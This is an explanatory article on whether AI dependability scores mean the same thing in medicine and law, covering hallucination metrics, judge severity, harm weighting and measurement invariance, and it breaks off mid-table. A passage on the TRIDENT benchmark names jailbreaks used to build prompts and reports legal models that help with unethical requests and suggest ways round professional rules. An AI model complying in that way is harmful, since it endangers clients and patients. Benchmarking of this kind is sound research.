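# Can a dependability score mean the same thing in medicine and in law?

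## What is a dependability score, and what comparisons are made with it?

A dependability score is a number that sums up how far people can rely on an AI system to do a job correctly and without harm. Testing firms, software vendors and university groups publish such scores, mostly for large language models, which produce text in reply to written requests. Some publishers break the results down by field, such as medicine or law. A hospital might use a product that scores 80 on medical questions, and a law firm might use another that scores 70 on legal ones. An insurer that covers both the hospital and the law firm may want to know whether the legal product is less dependable.

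Whether the two numbers support that conclusion is a question about measurement. Exam boards face the same question when they compare candidates who sat different papers. In psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities from test answers, measurement invariance is the condition under which a score means the same thing in two settings.

### Where the word comes from

Dependability is an engineering term that predates today's AI systems. In 1980 two professional bodies for computing set up a joint committee on the vocabulary of fault-tolerant machines. The work led to a 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which contains two definitions of dependability. The older one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The newer one is a test that a system passes if its failures are neither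 more frequent nor more severe than is acceptable.

The taxonomy treats dependability as a combination of several attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of that service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is the ease of repair and change. A system can do well on one attribute and poorly on another. For example, a legal search tool that always responds but occasionally returns a made-up case is highly available but not very reliable, while a drug-interaction checker that is never wrong but often offline has the opposite problem.

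Avižienis and colleagues wrote that a specification must state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for a given environment of use, and that some systems do not need every attribute of dependability. They also wrote that there was not yet a consensus on how to measure dependability.

### What goes into a score

Dependability scores for AI systems draw mainly on four kinds of result. Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of claims or answers that are fabricated or unsupported. Some tests count claims and others count answers, so readers need to know which was counted to interpret the rate. Refusal tests measure how often a system declines improper requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Consistency tests check whether the outcome stays the same when a task is repeated.

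Researchers have proposed several ways of organising these results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes four dimensions from safety-critical engineering: consistency, robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change), predictability (whether the system can recognise that it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the consequences of failure are). It treats capability separately, because a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. It also notes that most failures of such systems are harmless but a few are catastrophic, a difference that a simple count of failures would miss. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) calculates a composite score as a weighted sum of robustness, calibration (how well a model's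 confidence matches its accuracy) and other measures.

The lists overlap, but there is no agreed dependability score. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that the related concept of trustworthiness is also contested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes cases in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and notes that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. Anyone who publishes a single score has therefore chosen what to count and how much weight to give each part.

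### Items, traits, judges and log-odds

An item is one question, prompt or task in a test. If a model answers 430 of 500 items correctly, its score is 86%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that people report such a score because they expect it to reflect something more general than performance on those 500 items, such as reasoning ability or factual reliability.

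That more general property, the trait, cannot be observed directly, so testers infer it from the answers. The inference can be wrong even when the score is perfectly stable. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a coding test whose items come from a popular tutorial site, so the top-scoring models are those that had memorised the solutions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, similarly distinguishes a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks under one scoring procedure, from a claim of reliability, which concerns the probability of failure-free service in future use under stated conditions.

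A judge is the person or model that marks an answer as acceptable or not. Judges make mistakes, and testers can estimate how many. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, using an automatic judge that looks up the sources a model cites. Two human annotators agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported the claim attached to it, and the automatic judge matched their consensus on 87.9%. That check used ten responses to research questions, so it doesn't show how well the judge performs on legal and medical answers.

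Log-odds express a percentage on a different scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A system that passes 75% of items has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. At 50% the log-odds are zero, and at 25% they are about −1.1. The scale is useful because percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds about 1.2 because it removes two thirds of the errors.

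### Two schemes that score by industry

The first scheme is a test of factual knowledge from a firm that benchmarks AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current since October 2026, covers six fields, Health and Law among them. The method goes back to Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who generated 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics. A model answers without tools or search, under an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second model acts as judge and sorts each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The headline index is then

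100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

and runs from −100 to 100. Suppose a model faces 100 items and gets 50 right, 10 partly right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its index is 30 and its accuracy 50%. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because Jackson and colleagues divide the 20 wrong answers by the 50 items that the model did not get right.

Which model ranks higher can depend on the measure used. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures give an index of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku ranked higher on the index despite its lower accuracy. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36. On the current page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the index with 54, Claude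 Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy with 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Artificial Analysis scales the colours in its chart of field results within each field, so green in the Law column marks the best legal score and green in the Health column marks the best medical one. The colours show which model leads in each field, but not whether models do better in law or in medicine. The same page also gives a reason for caution when comparing scores from different sets of questions. When version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

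The second scheme comes from Credo AI, a company that sells software for AI governance. Its Model Trust Scores are based on other people's published benchmark results, including a long series of refusal tests. The company rates each benchmark from 1 to 5 for its relevance to a particular use, such as diagnostic support or contract analysis, and weights the results accordingly. This gives each model a capability score and a safety score for each use. Credo AI then averages across the uses within an industry to give each model a figure for healthcare, another for law, and so on. The models in the published tables, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are long superseded, but the method shows how an industry score is calculated.

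Scores with the same name can also have different components. Credo AI rated four capability benchmarks as highly relevant to a legal reasoning assistant, one to a diagnostic support system and none to a system that predicts patient risk. Models had higher capability scores in law than in many other industries. Credo AI says this may be because they are actually better at legal work, or because some industries have more benchmarks than others. Where a model lacks test results, the scheme uses a deliberately pessimistic starting value, so a low safety score can mean bad results or missing ones.

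### Four comparisons

People use scores like these for four kinds of comparison:

1. Two systems within one field. Which of two models makes fewer errors on medical questions?
2. One system across two fields. Is the same model more dependable in law than in medicine?
3. A medical system against a legal one. Is this diagnostic assistant more dependable than that contract reviewer?
4. Both fields under one standard, either a single pass mark or a single ranking that pools the results.

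Comparing two systems within one field needs the fewest assumptions. Both answer the same items and are graded by the same judge, so hard items or a strict judge tend to lower both scores. The comparison can still be skewed. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write and filter their questions, and they concede that the wording may suit models in the GPT-5 family. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also warns that rankings change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

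Some comparisons test one system on different questions in two fields. Fan and colleagues checked claims in Claude Opus 4.5's answers about legal cases and medical guidelines. Without web search, 44.8% of the legal claims they checked were hallucinated, against 85.6% of the medical ones. With web search, the medical rate was slightly lower than the legal one, at 29.2% against 33.0%. The legal questions came mostly from an existing legal research test and from bar exams, while a language model wrote the medical ones from guideline documents, so part of the difference between the fields may come from the questions.

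Setting a medical system against a legal one changes the system and the items at once, and often the judge too. Two lines of invented results show what that costs:

- Systems A and B take the same 100 medical items. A gets 80 right and B gets 70.
- System M takes 100 medical items and gets 80 right. System L takes 100 legal items and gets 70 right.

Both lines have the same percentages and so the same gap in log-odds, 0.54 (about 1.39 against 0.85). Apart from luck, the gap between A and B comes from how the two systems handle those items, but the gap between M and L may come from the items alone. If the legal items are harder by 0.54 on the log-odds scale, M and L are equally dependable, and if they are harder by more than that, L is the better system. A stricter legal judge would have the same effect as harder items. The two scores don't rule out any of these possibilities, so anyone who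 ranks M above L is assuming that the two tests are equally hard and the two judges equally strict.

If both fields share a pass mark of 75%, M passes and L fails. This is fair only if the tests match and 75% is also good enough in both fields. Under the engineering definition it might not be, because the acceptable frequency and severity of failures depend on the use. Credo AI says its own scores compare models with one another and do not yet correspond to thresholds of suitability for real work.

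Pooled rankings rest on similar assumptions, but these are harder to see. Fan and colleagues average each model's hallucination rates over their four fields. Without web search and at the default settings, GPT-5.2 ranks slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with an average of 58.8% against 60.0%, largely because its rate in medicine is 13 points lower. On legal cases Opus has the lower rate, 44.8% against 46.4%, so a law firm that chose by the average would pick the model that did slightly worse on legal work. The average also mixes units, because the rates for law, medicine and research are shares of claims, while the rate for coding is a share of whole responses.

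## Do medical and legal scores count the same failures?

To turn a set of answers into a score, test designers have to decide what to count, what makes an answer a failure, who applies that standard, and how much each failure matters. Fan and colleagues' average combines claims in law and medicine with whole responses in coding, so even a single test can count different things in different fields. Most medical and legal tests come from separate teams, who make all four decisions for their own purposes.

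### The unit: sentences, claims or answers

Two published hallucination rates, measured in different units, seem to show that AI is far more dependable in medicine than in law. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written clinical notes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) found that legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries.

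The medical figure comes from 18 experiments. In each, a language model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence and marked it as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The final count was 191 hallucinations among 12,999 sentences in 450 notes.

To get the legal figure, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 queries to three commercial products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. They counted a response as hallucinated if even one sentence contained incorrect information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. The rates apply to the 2024 generation of tools.

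A rate per sentence can be converted into a rate per document. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and sentences fail independently, then a document of n sentences is free of hallucinations with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The clinical notes averaged 29 sentences. With p = 1.5% and n = 30, the formula predicts that about 36% of notes contain a hallucination. Measured per document, the medical rate is slightly higher than that of the worst legal tool, although it looked at least eleven times lower in the published figures. The per-document rate rises with length, so at the same rate per sentence, 60% of notes with 60 sentences would contain a hallucination.

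The 36% figure assumes that the errors are independent, which is probably wrong. A model that misreads a drug name early in a note may repeat the mistake in the treatment plan, putting two bad sentences in one document. If each of the 191 sentences were in a different note, 42% of notes would be affected. If they were packed into as few notes as possible, they would fill about seven, or 1.6%. The 36% is near the top of that range. Asgari and colleagues also pooled experiments with widely different results. One way of prompting the model produced 4 major hallucinations in 25 notes, and another produced 25.

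A more recent legal study makes it possible to check the formula, because it measures the same answers in both units. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The questions concerned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the civil code of Luxembourg. Depending on the system and the law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Four of the eight systems had these results on the GDPR, where BM25 and E5 are two methods of search:

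| System | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers with a hallucination | Answers predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 29% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 20% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 35% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 23% |

The predictions use each system's hallucinated claims divided by its total claims, which is 1.9% for BM25 with GPT-5. The published 1.5% appears to be an average over answers, which gives short and long answers equal weight.

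The formula works well for systems that give short answers but overestimates the share of affected answers for the system that gives the longest ones. This is partly because answers vary in length and partly because hallucinations cluster in some answers. The same is likely true of 30-sentence clinical notes, so the real share of affected notes is probably below 36%.

The choice of unit also changes which system looks better. GPT-5 with BM25 has half the failure rate per claim of GPT-4 with E5, but the same rate per answer because its answers are much longer. GPT-4 with BM25 does better than Mixtral per claim but worse per answer. Neither unit is right for every use. A doctor who reviews a draft note before signing it may care about how many corrections it needs. A lawyer who files a brief can face sanctions over a single invented case, as one in New York did after relying on ChatGPT, so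 the rate per answer is closer to what matters.

Even the legal range depends partly on the test questions, so it should not be read as a property of law. When Das and colleagues repeated their test with questions a legal expert wrote by hand, the rate for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code rose from 8.3% of answers to 33.8%. The range in medicine is even wider. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, lists reported hallucination rates from 1.47%, which is Asgari and colleagues' result, to 61.6%.

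The choice of denominator also affects comparisons within a single study. Asgari and colleagues also counted omissions, which are relevant statements from the consultation that the note left out. They found 1,712 among 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. That percentage is a little over twice the one for hallucinations, but the hallucination percentage is based on note sentences, and transcripts are much longer than notes. Per note, there were 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one.

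The legal study calculated hallucination rates over all queries, including those a tool did not properly answer. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, refused to answer or answered without proper citations on more than 60% of queries, and Magesh and colleagues classed these responses as incomplete, not hallucinated. If the tool hallucinated on about 17% of all queries, the bottom of the published range, it did so on more than 40% of the queries that remained. A buyer who saw only the 17% figure might think the tool's complete answers were more accurate than they were.

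### The standard: what makes an answer wrong

Even in the same unit, the clinical and legal figures wouldn't be comparable, because the two teams checked accuracy against different sources. Asgari and colleagues compared each note with the transcript, so a sentence that faithfully recorded a doctor's wrong dose would pass. Magesh and colleagues compared each answer with current law. Lexis+ AI, for example, gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion restrictions, although the US Supreme Court had overruled the case behind it in 2022. The answer was wrong as legal advice, even though it would have been a faithful summary of the old case.

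Which failures a score counts depends more on the task than on the field. Magesh and colleagues note that checking the output against the input would matter more for tools that analyse contracts or summarise documents. A legal summariser and a clinical note-writer could therefore share a standard, but a legal research tool would need a different one.

Some medical definitions are broader than either of these. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucination into seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. Under that definition, an answer can count as a hallucination even if every statement in it is true.

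Testers also have to decide how to count statements that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Das and colleagues count them as hallucinations in their main figures but not in a second, stricter set. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, the share of answers affected by hallucinations falls from 36.2% to 5.3% under the strict rule. The strict figures need some care, though, because on the civil code they are higher than the main figures for several systems. That could not happen if the strict rule simply counted fewer of the same claims.

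*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety test for finance, law and medicine. It measures whether a model refuses requests that would breach the relevant profession's ethics code, using the codes of the CFA Institute for financial analysts, the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association. A legal prompt might ask how to leak a client's details to the press, and a medical one how to open a patient's chart in secret.

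Hui and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety training, to generate 1,000 candidate prompts per field. Three annotators with training in the field reviewed each candidate, and the team kept only those that all three judged to be a clear violation. This left 2,635 prompts: 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. The annotators needed at least a bachelor's degree, relevant coursework and a score of 90% on an ethics quiz, but not a professional licence.

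The team then tested 19 models, running each prompt three times. Two language models, Claude 3.5 and Gemma 2-9B, scored every response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The team averaged the two scores, so a lower result is safer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused reliably in all three fields. Several specialised models did badly, including the legal models DISC-LawLLM and Saul-7B, which often treated an unethical request as an ordinary client's question and suggested a way round the rules. These models are now old, but the design of the test still shows what a comparison across fields involves.

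Nine of the 19 models were specialised, three for each field, and Hui and colleagues tested these only in their own field. So the legal model Saul-7B has no medical score, and the medical model Meditron has no legal score. If Saul scored 2.0 in law and Meditron scored 2.0 in medicine, we could infer little from the match alone, because both the model and the prompts would differ.

For the ten models that took all three parts, the legal and medical scores come from the same model. Even then, a legal 2.0 and a medical 2.0 would mean the same level of safety only if the two parts had several things in common, including prompts that are equally easy to recognise as improper. A model could easily miss what is wrong with the legal prompt that asks for a memo encouraging colleagues to be extra aggressive in cross-examination. A request to open a chart in secret is much more obviously improper. If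 one field has more prompts of the obvious kind, models will score better there without being any safer. Psychometricians treat this as a question of scalar invariance, one of the formal conditions for comparing average scores.

The three codes also divide misconduct differently. The medical code has nine broad principles, such as "Patient Privacy", while the legal code has about 50 rules, some on narrow matters such as advertising. That gives about 93 prompts per medical principle and 18 per legal rule. Reviewers discarded 163 of the medical candidates, 113 of the legal ones and 89 of the financial ones. They discarded any candidate they disagreed on, so they probably removed more hard cases from medicine than from finance.

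Two models that behave very differently can also both average 2.0. One gives every prompt a slightly hedged refusal, scored 2. The other refuses three quarters of the requests outright and fully carries out the rest, which makes it much more dangerous for most purposes.

A model that refused everything would earn a perfect score, so Hui and colleagues also ran 2,000 harmless prompts per field. No model wrongly refused more than 1.2% of them. These prompts came from existing question sets on case law, financial reports and medical exams. They are a fairly easy check, because an overcautious model would be more likely to refuse harmless questions about ethics.

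Other studies use scales that look similar but mean something else. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* rates patient safety from 1 to 5, with higher scores better. Notes by a language model averaged 4.06 and notes by physicians averaged 4.50. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, rates harmfulness from 1 to 3. A score of 2 is close to a refusal in TRIDENT, a poor rating for a handoff note and the midpoint of the stroke scale.

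### The judge: strict and lenient markers

Two judges can apply the same written standard and still give different scores, because one is stricter. Psychometricians call this strictness the judge's severity.

The same people rarely rate model output in both medicine and law. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated the output of language models in health care. The raters were mostly clinicians from a single specialty, in panels of five or fewer, and they commonly used five-point scales and criteria written by each study's researchers. Yang, Ko and Woo conclude that a universal standard would be hard to apply even within health care, because studies of clinical work and of public health looked for different qualities.

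For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Two experts and three language models each marked answers to 101 of the tasks. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.589 between the two experts and ranged from 0.535 to 0.605 between the language models and the experts. The models therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

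Agreement of this kind does not show that judges are equally severe. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers:

- Judge A passes 80. Judge B passes 60 of those 80 and nothing else. They disagree on 20 answers, and kappa is 0.55.
- Judges C and D each pass 70. C passes 10 that D fails, and D passes 10 that C fails. They also disagree on 20 answers, and kappa is 0.52.

Kappa is almost the same for both pairs, but replacing A with B would lower a system's score by 20 points, while replacing C with D would not change it.

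A correlation can completely hide a gap between an automated judge's scores and those of human experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how well an automated judge tracks human ratings when there is money for only a few of them. It notes that an expert oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. Two of the paper's four measures are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores. A judge that scored every answer exactly one point lower than the human experts would therefore have a perfect rank correlation with them.

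TRIDENT used the same two-model jury in all three fields, which removes one source of difference. But a jury can be stricter in one field than in another, for instance because it applies medical ethics more accurately than the rules on conflicts of interest. Hui and colleagues checked the jury against human annotators on 25 prompts, all from finance. The average difference per prompt was between 0.0 and 0.3 points for the five models in the check. That is good agreement, but the check didn't test agreement in law or medicine. If the jury scored legal responses 0.3 points too high and medical ones correctly, a model that deserved 2.0 in both fields would get 2.3 in law.

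Exam boards have a method for estimating severity, the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, for answers that either pass or fail, it is

log-odds of a pass = θ − δ − α

where θ is the system's level of the trait, δ is the difficulty of the item and α is the severity of the judge. Take a system with θ = 1.5 and an item with δ = 0. A judge of average severity (α = 0) will pass the answer 82% of the time. A stricter judge with α = 0.5 will pass it 73% of the time. When the marks overlap enough, a computer can estimate all three quantities together and then work out what score each system would have received from an average judge. For scales with several steps, such as 1 to 5, the model has extra terms for the distance between steps.

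Judges' severity (α) can be separated from the difficulty of the items (δ) only if several judges mark some of the same answers. If lawyers mark only legal answers and doctors mark only medical ones, a low legal score could mean hard legal items or strict lawyers. The model fits the data equally well either way, because raising every lawyer's α by 0.5 and lowering every legal item's δ by 0.5 leaves all the predictions unchanged. This is the normal situation, since few people are qualified to mark both fields.

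An automated jury can mark work in both medicine and law, but the formula above gives each judge a single severity. If the jury's severity differs between the fields, the model needs another term. Estimating that term requires comparable human marks from both fields, and more marks from the same jury won't help.

### The weight: equal rates and unequal harm

Even if the unit, the standard and the judge all matched, two systems with the same failure rate could do very different amounts of harm. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its seriousness, added up over all the kinds that can occur.

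In an invented example, a medical system and a legal system each fail on 20 of 1,000 jobs. A minor failure causes 1 unit of harm and a major one causes 50.

- The medical system has 16 minor failures and 4 major ones. The total harm is 16 + 4 × 50 = 216, or 0.216 per job.
- The legal system has 18 minor failures and 2 major ones. The total harm is 18 + 2 × 50 = 118, or 0.118 per job.

Both systems fail on 2% of jobs, but the medical system's expected harm per job is 1.8 times the legal system's. With the same mix of minor and major failures, the legal system would have to fail on almost 3.7% of jobs to do as much harm.

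This result depends on treating major legal and medical failures as equally bad. If a major legal failure counted as 100 units, say because it meant a wrongful deportation, the legal total would be 218, about the same as the medical total. Testing can't settle how bad a wrongful deportation is compared with a missed diagnosis. Anyone who combines medical and legal failures in one number has to choose how to weight them, even if they choose to count every failure as 1.

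Most AI safety benchmarks don't separate more harmful failures from less harmful ones. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on the share of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Others relied on the developers' own judgement or on labels from a language model.

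Levels alone are not enough to calculate harm. If nobody has established that the step from 4 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, averages of the scores have no clear meaning. Yu and colleagues point to better-grounded scales, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine. They also recommend adjusting for how often each kind of request occurs in real use, and show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied deployment risk.

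Medical researchers have begun to do this kind of weighting. Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that standard, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were major, so counting the two kinds of error equally would understate how serious a typical hallucination is. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations, 286 to 84.

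Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted failure mode, effects and criticality analysis to clinical text written by AI. In this engineering method, analysts list the ways a process can go wrong and rank them by how much they matter. Such analysis is still unusual. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed the risks to patients.

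PRBench has weights for law and finance, but they measure how much a criterion matters to the quality of one particular answer. Experts gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, using six levels from "critically detrimental" to "critically important". Each task counts equally in the average, so a ruinous mistake about a small tenancy deposit can lower a model's score as much as one about a company merger.

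Another approach is to make the scoring stricter in fields where mistakes are dangerous. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) describes an answer about heart attacks that lists three symptoms correctly and then wrongly refers the patient to a therapist instead of a hospital. Three of its four statements are right, so an ordinary average gives it 0.75, although an expert might give it 0.3 to 0.5. Meshkov proposes a power mean, an average with an exponent that controls how much bad statements lower the result. For statements scored 1, 1, 1 and 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.81, while a power mean with an exponent of −2 is 0.46. The stricter score may well give a better warning within medicine. But if medical answers have a stricter exponent than legal ones, the same pattern of mistakes will get a lower score in medicine by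 design, and the two scores can no longer be compared directly.

Safety engineers handle the problem differently: they start from the consequences and work back to a tolerable rate of failure. Yu and colleagues cite safety integrity levels as an example. These come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown equipment. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, the four levels are ranges for the probability that it fails when needed:

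| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a chemical plant would have a fatal accident once every 10 years without protection, and the operator and regulator will tolerate one every 5,000 years. The shutdown system then has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it at level 2. If the accident would kill many people instead of one, the tolerable frequency would be lower and the required level higher.

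Industries have adapted this idea in different ways. Carmakers assign levels A to D according to how serious an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver can regain control. Aircraft certification aims to keep catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. The standard for medical device software has three classes, based on whether a fault could cause no injury, a minor injury, or death or serious injury. It sets development requirements for each class but no numerical failure rate. Legal software has no established scheme of this kind. Levels from one industry do not convert directly to those of another. For example, level D for a car is not equivalent to level 4 in a chemical plant.

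Strong safety claims based on targets like these would need a lot of testing. To establish with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials, representative of real use, with no dangerous failures. TRIDENT has 2,635 prompts across its three fields combined.

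## What does measurement invariance require?

Two tests can have the same unit, standard, judge and weights and still give different scores to equally dependable systems, for example because one test has harder items. Measurement invariance rules this out. It holds when systems with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores in every setting:

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

In this equation, x is the score, η (eta) is the level of the trait, and g is the setting, such as medicine or law. F(x | η) is the probability that a system at level η scores x or less. The equation means that if you already know how dependable a system is, knowing which field the test came from doesn't help you predict its score.

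Suppose a hundred equally dependable systems take a medical test and a legal one. If they average 80 in medicine and 70 in law, the scores are not invariant. The scores also fail to be invariant if both averages are 80 but the legal scores are more spread out, because invariance requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same.

Scores can be invariant and still differ between groups. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, distinguish whether two groups' scores are comparable from whether they are equal. If the legal systems on the market are less dependable than the medical ones, their scores will be lower even under perfect invariance, and the gap will reflect that difference in dependability.

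Invariance also doesn't establish that a test measures the right thing. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, point out that the variable a statistical model extracts from test answers is not the same as the concept researchers have in mind. If a medical test and a legal test both measured how cautiously the tested model words its answers, their scores could be comparable but have little to do with dependability.

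### Origins in factor analysis

In 1935 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote that the abilities that define a test in one population should be the same as those that define it in another. The statistician Harold Hotelling wrote "Is this possible?" in the margin. Sterner quotes this comment at the front of a thesis on measurement invariance.

Thurstone was writing about factor analysis, a method for inferring a few unobserved traits from the correlations among many scores. In 1971 Karl Jöreskog published a way to fit one factor model to several groups at once, and in 1974 Dag Sörbom extended it to the groups' averages. In *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993), Meredith took the definition above from earlier work by Mellenbergh and worked out what a factor model must look like to satisfy it.

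Meredith's example was twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. Three general abilities did not explain all the differences between the two groups' averages. Meredith attributed the remaining gap on a test of general information, for instance, to the men's higher level of education. A man and a woman with the same general abilities would therefore have different expected scores on that test.

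### The factor model

For a single trait, the factor model is

x = ν + λη + ε

- x is the observed score on an item or a test.
- ν (nu) is the intercept, the expected score of a system with η = 0.
- λ (lambda) is the loading, the number of points that one more unit of the trait adds to the expected score.
- η is the system's level of the trait. The trait has no natural unit, so analysts usually set 0 at the average of a reference group and 1 at one standard deviation above it.
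- ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky choice of questions or a judge's slip. It averages zero.

Suppose a medical test has ν = 80 and λ = 5, and a legal test has ν = 70 and λ = 5. A system with η = 0 has an expected score of 80 on the medical test. A system with η = 1 is more dependable, but its expected score on the legal test is only 70 + 5 × 1 = 75. Ranking the two by expected score would therefore put the less dependable system first.

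The test features described in the previous section all affect these numbers. Harder items or a stricter judge usually lower ν. A test has a low λ if most of its items are so easy that good and mediocre systems both pass them. Switching from a rate per claim to a rate per answer can change both ν and λ.

Nobody can observe η, so analysts need several items or sub-scores from each field to estimate ν and λ. The model predicts how these scores vary together. If two sub-scores have loadings of 5 and 3, and η has a variance of 1, their covariance should be 5 × 3 = 15. The model also predicts that each sub-score's average will be ν plus λ times the group's average trait level.

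### Four levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish four levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

| Level | What is equal in both fields | What testers can compare across fields |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | No scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | The size of differences and improvements |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (ν) | One system in two fields, a medical system with a legal one, or both fields in one ranking |
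| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Also individual systems against one pass mark |

Comparing two systems within one field requires none of these levels of invariance, as long as the items work the same way for both. The intercept cancels out, so the difference between the systems' expected scores is λ(η₁ − η₂), and the more dependable system has the higher expected score.

Analysts test the levels with a series of nested models. They start with a model in which the loadings and intercepts can differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the variances. Each model is a restricted version of the previous one, so it can never fit the data better, and analysts judge each restriction by how much worse the fit becomes.

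#### Configural invariance

Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same trait or traits in each group. To test it, analysts fit the unrestricted model to all the groups and check whether it describes the data acceptably. Configural invariance would fail if, for example, accuracy and the refusal of improper requests reflected one trait in medicine but two separate traits in law.

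Leitgöb and colleagues say that this level allows no meaningful comparison between groups. In the example, λ could still be 5 or 50 in law, so a five-point gap in one field could correspond to almost any gap in the other.

#### Metric invariance

Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which make differences comparable. In the example, both loadings are 5. If one update raises the medical system from 80 to 85 and another raises the legal system from 75 to 80, both systems have improved by one unit of the trait, even though the intercepts differ by 10 points.

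Now suppose that the legal loading is 10:

| Trait level (η) | Medical score | Legal score if λ = 5 | Legal score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
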